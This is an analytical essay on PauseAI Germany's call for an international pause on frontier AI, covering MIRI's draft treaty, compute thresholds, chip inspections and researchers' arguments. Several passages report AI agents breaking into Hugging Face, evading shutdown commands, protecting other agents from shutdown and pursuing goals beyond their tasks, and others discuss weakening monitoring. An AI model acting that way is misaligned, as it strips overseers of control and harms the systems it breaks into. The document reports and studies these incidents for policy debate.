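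Even so, the stops partly support the protesters' argument. A company in an intense race halted frontier training twice in about two months and survived, although it reported great costs and delays, so a halt is possible in practice. But neither stop tested whether competitors in several countries could be made to halt too.

### Did the warnings bring people to the Brandenburg Gate?

The main evidence that Amodei's essay led to PauseAI Germany's first rally is that the rally took place within days of it. Anyone in Berlin who followed the news could have known about the warnings before the rally. Euronews had published *Anthropic-Chef Amodei* (2026) in German by half past six on the Saturday evening. On the Monday morning it published *KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst* (2026), whose headline refers to growing worry about a loss of control.

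The rally's small size is evidence against the warnings having had a large effect. Millions of people could have read that the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down, but about 30 came to the Brandenburg Gate. All of them could already have been members of PauseAI Germany. If so, the warnings may have affected when they came, or how urgent it felt, without persuading anyone new.

The same earlier events could also have prompted both the essay and the rally. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident, and Schmidt discussed incidents at AI companies on German radio in early August, five weeks before the essay. Supporters alarmed by reports of these incidents might have come to the September rally even if Amodei had written nothing.

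The November rally is even harder to connect to any one warning. OpenAI's second pause and Anthropic's October report had made the news by then, but the more convenient date could also explain the larger turnout.

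## What would a pause stop, and how could it be enforced?

PauseAI Germany wants governments to set the beginning and end of a pause by treaty, whereas OpenAI chose for itself when to begin and end its stops in 2026. The most exact version of the group's demand is *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), a single paragraph that it filed with the Bundestag's lobby register on 28 January. In it, the group asks for a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public approval and broad scientific consensus that development is safe.

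The paragraph also says the agreement should include an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to approve training runs and assess safety. Technical thresholds would determine which systems need approval. Independent testers would examine systems before release, and states would have ways to verify each other's compliance. The group wants Germany to press for this in the European Union and the United Nations.

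### A ban, a pause and "new models"

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave every company free to train its next model. The part that would stop models now is the approval system, under which a company would have to apply before any training run above the threshold, and the authority could refuse. But the group's entry gives no figure for the threshold, so it doesn't show which models would need approval.

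The pause could also last longer than the word suggests, because the group sets two conditions for ending it but no end date. It appears to have taken both conditions from the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 130,000 people have signed. The group quotes the statement on its home page, *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* ("We can still prevent the loss of control over AI").

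The ban would stay if either condition were unmet, for example if nearly all AI researchers were satisfied but most of the public was not. The group does not say who would decide whether there is a consensus, or whether an opinion poll would be enough to show public approval. Its November demand for guaranteed safety and democratic control sounds stricter, since scientists can agree that something is safe enough without being able to guarantee its safety. The difference may be unintended, though, because one text is a register entry and the other a press release.

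### From GPT-4 to the frontier

The international network has been more specific about the threshold. On 9 October 2024 PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". This covered any general-purpose model that had over 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI exempted narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The EU's AI Act uses the same 10^25 figure to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk", but it gives their developers extra duties rather than banning the models.

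By 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had removed GPT-4's name and replaced the third test with a score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored just over 86 per cent, so the threshold had hardly changed. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* now describes the network's goal as halting frontier AI development globally, without specifying a model or a number.

The figures from February 2025 seem to be the network's most recent. The pause would cover any new general-purpose model that meets at least one of the three tests. The exam score has become the strictest test because many cheap models now reach it. PauseAI also wanted much smaller training runs to need the authority's approval, and gave one billion parameters as an example. A model of that size can run on a phone, so the authority would have to review many models that it had no particular reason to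 stop.

The pause could become permanent, because in both versions PauseAI added that aligning AI may be impossible and that, if so, nobody should ever train such systems.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

PauseAI Germany's home page points to a draft agreement that governments could sign, written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose staff have long warned about superintelligence. PauseAI Germany calls the draft "one possible solution", so it has not adopted every clause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft as one example of such an agreement. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that its drafters were not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

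*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement. It would limit training compute, the number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

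| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer declares the run beforehand, and inspectors approve and monitor it |
| More than 10^24 | Governments prohibit the run |
| More than 10^23, as further training of a model that predates the treaty | Governments prohibit the run |

The ban begins at a tenth of PauseAI's figure. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below DeepSeek-V3's total to leave a margin for better training methods. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit.

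Those older models would stay in use. Many are available for anyone to download, so no government could take them back. Developers could correct the models' faults with modest further training, but could not train much larger successors. The authority could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests.

The draft's ban on superintelligence can also cover models that fall short of it. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, governments are to assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, and they need not prove that the training run would have produced it.

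Under MIRI's draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and either country could veto changes to it. PauseAI wanted a process for making the treaty that no single country could veto. Germany could join the treaty and accept inspections, but it would have no vote unless the two founding members enlarged the council. This is awkward for a campaign that asks the German government to take the lead, because Germany could help start the negotiations and then have little say in when the pause ends.

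The draft has no fixed end date either. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might last for decades, and that governments could lift them after researchers have built a multi-year record of solving alignment problems. Unlike PauseAI Germany, they don't make public approval a condition.

### Finding the chips

Enforcement starts with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and governments can count chips more easily than computing operations. Scher and colleagues would give each government 120 days from the treaty taking effect to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and bring it into a declared facility. The government would then give the authority a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might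 have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they were.

Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The number also fits the compute limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, an undeclared cluster just under the limit would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where approval becomes necessary, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibition begins.

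Governments would find the largest sites quickly. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses so much land and electricity that it is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find sites that small, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

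New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. Inspectors could therefore follow most new chips from the factory to the data centre. China's growing domestic chip industry is an exception, which is one reason a treaty without China would not work. Taiwan's status is a further complication, because it makes most of the chips but many states do not recognise it. The drafters note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

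### Declaring, approving and inspecting a training run

Before a training run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to the training data, and estimate the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at the facility and would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer was using only techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the authority could order a halt.

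Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly training a new model on chips meant for running existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. An operator could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would let people use existing models but prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and heat, and repeat some of the declared computations to check the results. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

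Security features built into the chips might eventually do some of this remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate that features that could withstand tampering by a competent state would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the researchers would rely on people on site.

The draft lets a country request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site on the basis of credible information. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so as long as it consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the most able to run a large secret project. The drafters' main answer is that the two would keep spying on each other. The drafters also want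 to protect whistleblowers and offer asylum to those who need it.

A country that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the other country would have to give within five days. The council could then demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for economic sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow governments to sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Neither PauseAI Germany's register entry nor its November press release mentions military force. Still, anyone who proposes a binding ban has to explain what happens when a country ignores it, and MIRI at least does so openly.

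### How far the comparison with the IAEA goes

PauseAI Germany's register entry cites the IAEA as its model, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has proposed an authority like it. The agency's daily work resembles what data-centre inspectors would have to do. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved the material. It protects the commercial secrets its inspectors learn. It also depends partly on intelligence from member states, as it did when it asked to inspect undeclared plutonium production in North Korea.

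The two systems also offer countries a similar bargain. A country without nuclear weapons may have nuclear power if it lets inspectors check that it isn't building a bomb. Under MIRI's draft, a country may keep and buy AI chips if it lets inspectors check that nobody is using them for prohibited training. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy the chips, which would give them a reason to join.

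The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on the power to approve training runs, because the IAEA checks what governments declare, while national regulators license the reactors. PauseAI Germany wants an international authority with much greater power, which could refuse a training run before it starts. Scher and colleagues find that national law has closer precedents for a permanent inspector, such as the American rule that a slaughterhouse may not operate unless a government inspector is on site.

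The IAEA can also detect physical material such as plutonium, which gives off radiation and can be weighed. But AI chips look the same whether they are training a new model or answering questions with an old one, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy in hours.

Another difference is that the nuclear inspectors' threshold is nearly fixed, while the computation needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls every year. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and the physics of the bomb prevents that figure from falling much.

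The nuclear treaty also doesn't require the established nuclear powers to give up their weapons under IAEA supervision. A pause would have to bind the leading AI countries first, which makes it closer to the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as START I in 1991, which led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The nuclear system has also survived some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs, and North Korea joined and later left. Supporters of an AI treaty believe that a single failure could be fatal, so they need a system that works better than the nuclear one.

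### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today. If developers' improved methods divide the number of operations needed for the same result by six each year, training will take 10^26 ÷ 6 operations after one year and 10^26 ÷ 36 after two.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the institute Epoch AI. They used 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. This let them compare models from different years that had never been given the same test, and estimate how much less computation a newer model needs for the same capability. MIRI's drafters relied on earlier research that put the gain at about threefold a year.

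| Years from now | Operations needed, at sixfold gains | Operations needed, at threefold gains | H100s needed to finish in four months, at sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 46 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 8 |

With sixfold yearly efficiency gains, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below PauseAI's old limit of 10^25 after about 15 months and below MIRI's limit of 10^24 after about two and a half years. With threefold gains, this would take just over two years and just over four. From then on, a company could legally train a model as good as the original, and later a better one.

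The last column, which uses the MIRI drafters' assumptions about how fast an H100 works, shows that the run would also get harder for inspectors to find. Today it needs a data centre large enough that intelligence services can probably find it. Two years later it needs 280 chips, well below the 1,000 at which the drafters are already unsure about detection. After four years it would fit on half of the largest cluster exempt from declaration.

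This drift may already have eliminated the margin in MIRI's draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations was a third of what DeepSeek-V3 had needed, so even a threefold efficiency gain over the following year would let a developer match that model within the limit. A sixfold gain would let the developer do so with half the permitted operations.

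In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A ban that began at 10^26 would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models. Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 they were, so it is unclear how many a limit of 10^25 would have stopped. Because outsiders often misjudge training compute, an authority enforcing a limit would need the developer's own records.

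A fixed limit on compute would still slow AI down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for frontier models by four to five times a year. Combined with sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, that growth would make training about 27 times more effective each year, or nearly five doublings. With compute capped, only the efficiency gains would remain, or about two and a half doublings. On this rough arithmetic, progress would continue at about half its former speed, whereas PauseAI Germany is asking for a pause.

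The example may exaggerate the drift. Researchers test many of their ideas in large experiments, so a cap on compute would probably slow their search for better methods. But AI systems could speed up that search if they take over more of the research.

### Lowering the limit

The simplest reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve, which MIRI's draft allows. The head of the technical authority could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only if the United States and China agreed to it within thirty days. The authority would regularly test newly trained models to learn how much developers could achieve with a given amount of compute.

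But the authority would have to divide the limits by six each year to cancel out sixfold gains. A ban that began at 10^24 operations would reach 10^22, a level that MIRI now thinks needs no supervision, in about two and a half years. The limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip in under two years. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. They conclude that an authority must either monitor a large amount of hardware from the start or keep extending its monitoring.

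As thresholds fall, enforcers would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. PauseAI has acknowledged that people may one day be able to train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars. Lowering the thresholds can therefore keep a pause enforceable for several years, but not for the decades it may last.

### Measuring ability directly

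A limit on ability would avoid the problem of efficiency, since a model that can do dangerous things would exceed it however cheap the training was. Ho and colleagues' scale shows how governments might express such a limit as a number. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this capability scale, GPT-4 reached 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, reached 2.65, while the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year. "More powerful than GPT-4" would mean a capability above 1.60, however many operations the training took.

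Timing is a difficulty because a model can't be tested before it exists. An authority could test it at intervals during training, as MIRI's draft permits, but if a dangerous ability appeared between two tests, the developer would already have built what the treaty was meant to prevent. A model could also stay below a limit on overall capability scores while being unusually good at hacking. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one involving images.

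In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Advocates of a pause worry most about these abilities.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested another measure that month, the pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better training methods lower the loss, so a company could not use them to avoid the limit, as it could with a compute threshold. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that loss does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that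 follows, so a company could respect the limit and still make its model much more capable. The proposal also relies on promises by individual companies, so it lacks the outside authority that PauseAI Germany wants.

### Limiting the research

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrict research into better training methods as well. Their draft would ban or supervise work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and on designing faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing illness or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress at the time.

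Both of PauseAI's proposals similarly include possible limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computer hardware. Such limits would go well beyond stopping a few large training runs, and the published demands at the Brandenburg Gate did not include them.

Governments would have to monitor people to enforce a research ban. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. The drafters cite the American government's control of nuclear secrets as a precedent, but atomic research began largely inside the state, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for years. A government could probably detect a secret project involving hundreds of people and thousands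 of chips, but it would have much more trouble detecting three people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

A limit on total computing power might achieve some of the same effect less intrusively. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the computing power a company uses to improve AI, including experiments. A company could not avoid the limit by splitting its work into many small runs, and it would have less computing power for finding efficiency gains. Safety research would be exempt, which gives companies an incentive to label other work as safety, so Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases toward the limit.

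Such a budget needs inspectors who can see what a company does with its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, mainly because it could help competitors. A company can therefore let inspectors in without telling the public everything they see, but under MIRI's draft the inspectors would include officials from China, and American companies would have to show them their training code.

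The promise that people could keep using existing models depends on those models being unable to do much forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but warned that if it changed, inspectors would also have to control what people do with finished models. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If today's models can help find better training methods, a ban on large training runs would not stop people from using them for that in any data centre still allowed to operate. Inspectors would then need to monitor what people ask the models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

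## What do researchers say for and against slowing down?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay appeared, the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for reporters, published nine researchers' views on it. Thilo Hagendorff leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart. Philipp Hennig, Jonas Geiping, Björn Ommer, Holger Hoos and Kristian Kersting work on machine learning, Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann on law, and Simon Wain-Hobson on viruses.

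Hagendorff and colleagues leaned towards regulation and testing overall. According to the center's summary, they found Amodei's proposals sensible but thought someone still had to work out the details, check them and fit them into existing regulation. They considered the risks real but hard to quantify. Someone could hold all these views and still oppose the pause that PauseAI Germany wants, because companies could keep training new models under a system of outside tests as long as the models passed.

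Hagendorff thought the direction was right, since safety tests take time and the technology was developing faster than people could test it. He doubted that Amodei's plan would work, partly because there were too few qualified people. He said Germany has no professorship in AI safety in the narrow sense and trains almost nobody who could examine a model independently. PauseAI Germany's treaty would face the same problem, because an international authority that approves training runs would need examiners.

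Wain-Hobson, the virologist on this panel, is relevant because his field has already been through a pause, and he has long criticized the research it concerned. In January 2012, about 40 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after about a year, when several governments had reviewed their safety rules. That pause was much easier to arrange than one in AI would be, because the researchers formed a small community and relied largely on public money.

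Hoos had backed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. He explained in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now* that he wanted to use the time to find weaknesses in existing systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. He expected the EU to finish its AI Act that year. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, by which time the leading companies had trained models well beyond GPT-4.

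In *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden*, Kettemann looks mainly to AI companies to make development safer. Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), focuses more on society. He told Müller in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* that companies were releasing highly capable systems before anyone could set up meaningful oversight.

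The day after the nine statements appeared, heise online's *Debatte über KI-Pause* (2026) described German-speaking researchers' reactions as mixed. The headline quoted the complaint that every commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter controls than AI. That is a better argument for inspection than for a pause, since food inspectors close only the dirty kitchens.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the future of AI, said "We must essentially shut down AI development" in n-tv's *Ex-OpenAI-Forscher fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026). His main concern was the industry's plan to automate AI research.

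Yann LeCun, by contrast, doubts that there is an emergency. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world, and he has criticised Amodei. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. But Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, The Decoder reported.

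### The professors' appeal

The largest show of academic support in Germany for an international agreement is an appeal that PauseAI Germany organised before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The group says 153 professors have signed it. The best known is Peter Scholze, a mathematician in Bonn who won the 2018 Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

The group describes what the professors signed as an appeal for an AI safety agreement, so a signature does not necessarily mean that a professor wants to stop training runs. Scholze's signature shows that the worry has spread beyond AI departments, but a mathematician has no special expertise in whether people can control an AI system. A signature from someone who trains such systems or has studied arms-control treaties would carry more weight on that point.

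The 153 professors who signed the appeal are about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 50,000 in Germany. Most of the others probably never saw the text, so the low share doesn't mean they disagree. The date is more informative because it shows that the early signatories were not simply following the companies' lead. The group launched the appeal five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and seven months before Amodei's essay.

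### How likely is a loss of control?

Hinton estimates a ten per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, according to *Wissenschaftler warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit*. Asked about this estimate, Hagendorff called such numbers "false precision", because no method produces the ten per cent figure and no data support it. An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve fails by counting failures, but there are no past losses of control over a superintelligence to count.

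Surveys show how many researchers share Hinton's worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a ten per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more research on reducing the risks. They answered in late 2023, before the incidents of 2026. Their answers are also guesses, so Hagendorff's criticism applies to them as much as to Hinton's.

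But the same criticism applies to low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no better method than Hinton. If nobody can calculate the probability, the dispute is about who has to prove what. Critics of a pause want evidence of danger before governments restrict a useful technology, while PauseAI Germany wants companies to show that more powerful systems are safe before building them. Governments already ask this of the makers of new medicines and the operators of nuclear power stations.

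Hagendorff thinks people will lose control gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. He expects them to hand decisions to systems whose output nobody checks in detail, until they no longer have the time or the technical means to take those decisions back. He considers a chain of small incidents likely, with people giving up a little more control each time. In experiments, AI agents have already got around shutdown commands, protected other agents from shutdown and pursued goals beyond their assignments. The damage is small while such agents have little access, and it grows as people give them more. He regards the Hugging Face break-in as an example of this pattern.

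A gradual loss would be more plausible than the scenario on many protest placards. It would also be less frightening in one way, because each incident gives people a chance to respond, as OpenAI did to Hugging Face. But a pause needs a starting point, and a slow decline has no obvious one.

A recent assessment of the danger by METR supports parts of both positions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, and its best guess was that the claim was correct.

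A model might be safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because its developer's safeguards would stop it, or because its training has given it good aims. METR based its verdict mainly on the first reason. Safeguards and good training could in principle keep working as models improve, but improvement by definition makes models less weak. In February, the annual International AI Safety Report had already found that general-purpose AI was still becoming more capable and AI agents more autonomous, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026).

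METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. METR found the risk low, which supports people who want proof of danger before slowing down, but it didn't find the proof of safety that others want, despite looking for it with unusually good access.

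In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that people's ability to oversee AI systems is declining. This weakens the case for waiting for clearer warning signs, which is reasonable only as long as people can still see them.

This evidence doesn't establish how likely a serious incident is in the next few years, but it makes one hard to dismiss and supports stricter testing now. Whether it also supports a pause depends on whether a pause would work and what harm it would do.

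### China and less careful developers

Many opponents of a pause accept that AI is dangerous but fear that a pause would make matters worse. Anthropic itself made this argument in June, warning in the German text *KI-Entwicklung pausieren* that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. The least cautious developer might be a Chinese company or another American one.

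This argument is strong against a pause by one company or one country, and PauseAI's founder makes it too. PauseAI Germany asks for a treaty so that competitors stop together. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a treaty is possible. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency* (2023), Andreas Krause, an AI researcher at ETH Zurich, doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze, given the huge commercial and strategic interests. Those interests were larger by 2026, when Schwarzwälder Bote's *Zähmung von KI aus politischen und wirtschaftlichen Gründen kaum möglich* reached much the same conclusion.

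Amodei's answer was to slow down from a position of strength. In a hypothetical case where American companies are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, they could spend six months on safety work and still be three months ahead. A larger lead would give them more time for this work, which is one reason to keep advanced chips out of China.

Hagendorff objected that Amodei had made his plan conditional on the United States extending its lead over China, and that a national arms race fits badly with a coordinated slowdown. If the Chinese government agreed to slow down while the United States cut off its chip supply, it would be agreeing to stay behind. Cutting off chips gives American companies time, but it also makes a treaty less attractive to China, whose signature matters most.

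The lead is also too short for the open-ended pause that PauseAI Germany wants. Companies can use it only once, and it would give them only months, while the people who drafted MIRI's treaty thought restrictions might have to last for decades. The lead could allow a slowdown of the kind Amodei described, with more testing before each release.

Some Chinese readers already distrust the American calls to slow down. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that Anthropic's June essay appeared days after reports that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The article also described the essay as a call for the world's major laboratories to slow or pause, although Anthropic had only asked for the option to do so. One university article does not represent the Chinese government's position,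 but it suggests how a proposal from an American company may sound in China, and why one from a country without a leading AI company, such as Germany, might get a fairer hearing.

Sebastian Koth, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, rejects the idea of a race. In the institute's *KI Innovation beruht auf Commons nicht Big Tech*, he argued for international cooperation instead of geopolitical competition. His position is closer to PauseAI Germany's approach than to Amodei's, but it leaves open what to do if the other side keeps racing.

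### What medicine and science would lose

Better AI could help scientists find drugs, diagnose illness and understand the body. If a pause delays this, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. AlphaFold 3, the protein program that alarmed Schmidt, shows that these benefits are real.

A pause on frontier models may sacrifice fewer benefits than it first appears, because it need not affect narrow systems. PauseAI's 2024 proposal and MIRI's draft both allow for them. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing general-purpose models, which many hospitals have barely begun to use. Sonntag, who works on AI in medicine, defends a positive view of "weak AI", the traditional term for systems that do particular tasks without general intelligence.

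Some cost would remain, because general-purpose models increasingly do scientific work that no narrow system can. A rough calculation shows how large a risk would justify it. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Suppose that future general-purpose models, which a pause would delay, could prevent one death in ten. Each year of delay would then cost six million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a risk of human extinction puts all of them at stake:

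6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 per cent

A one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For a 20-year pause, the reduction would have to exceed about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of ten per cent would accept even the longer pause if it removed a sixth of the danger. But anyone who puts the danger at one in 10,000 would reject even the one-year pause, because eliminating that danger entirely would reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points.

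The calculation counts only people alive now. Including future generations would make extinction look far worse and strengthen the case for a pause. Assuming that AI could prevent half of all deaths would raise the required reductions fivefold. Hagendorff's objection also applies, since nobody can measure how much a pause would reduce the risk. The arithmetic still helps show where people disagree. Two people who agree about the medical benefits can reach opposite conclusions because they differ about the danger and about whether a pause would reduce it.

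### Safety research on today's models

AI companies have long argued that researchers need the newest models to make AI safe. Some problems appear only in capable systems. The models of 2020 could not have cooperated in a break-in as OpenAI's agents did, so nobody could have studied this behaviour in them. On this view, researchers who work on old models during a pause may solve problems that the next models do not have and miss new ones.

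Supporters of a pause can answer that researchers still have much work to do on the current models. OpenAI's staff missed the July break-in for days, and the repairs they made in August didn't require a new model. If oversight becomes harder as models improve, as the UK AI Security Institute found, each new generation adds to the unfinished work.

The shortage of people is also a bigger constraint than the shortage of models. Germany could use a pause to create its first professorships in AI safety and train examiners, which takes years. It could do this without a pause, but the examiners would then start work on models several generations newer than the ones they trained on.

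Researchers also disagree about access to AI models. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute for computer science in Potsdam, wants AI companies to open their closed systems, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen*. University researchers could then study models that only company staff can now examine. This fits well with a pause if opening a system means letting outsiders inspect it, but conflicts with one if it means publishing the model for anyone to download, because no authority could later take the model back.

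Researchers at ETH Zurich worried in 2023 that a freeze would reduce openness. A company that secretly continued training would have a strong reason to stop publishing its results. This is a good argument against a freeze without inspectors. If inspectors could read companies' training code, outside knowledge of what companies do might increase, although much of it would stay confidential.

Developers can also make a sudden leap when a pause ends, because chips get cheaper and researchers keep finding better training methods in the meantime. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year and efficiency rises sixfold each year, the same budget would go about 60 times as far after a two-year pause (1.3² × 6² ≈ 61). Developers' safety staff would have to deal with that jump all at once.

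If training becomes 27 times more effective each year, two years without a pause would have brought a larger gain, of about 700 times. Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the pause, but they would advance much faster once it ended. The figure of 60 is also probably too high, since researchers who cannot run large experiments will find fewer improvements. An authority could make the jump more gradual by raising the limit in steps. The objection applies more to a pause with a fixed end date than to PauseAI Germany's version, which ends only when scientists agree that development is safe.

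### Present harms

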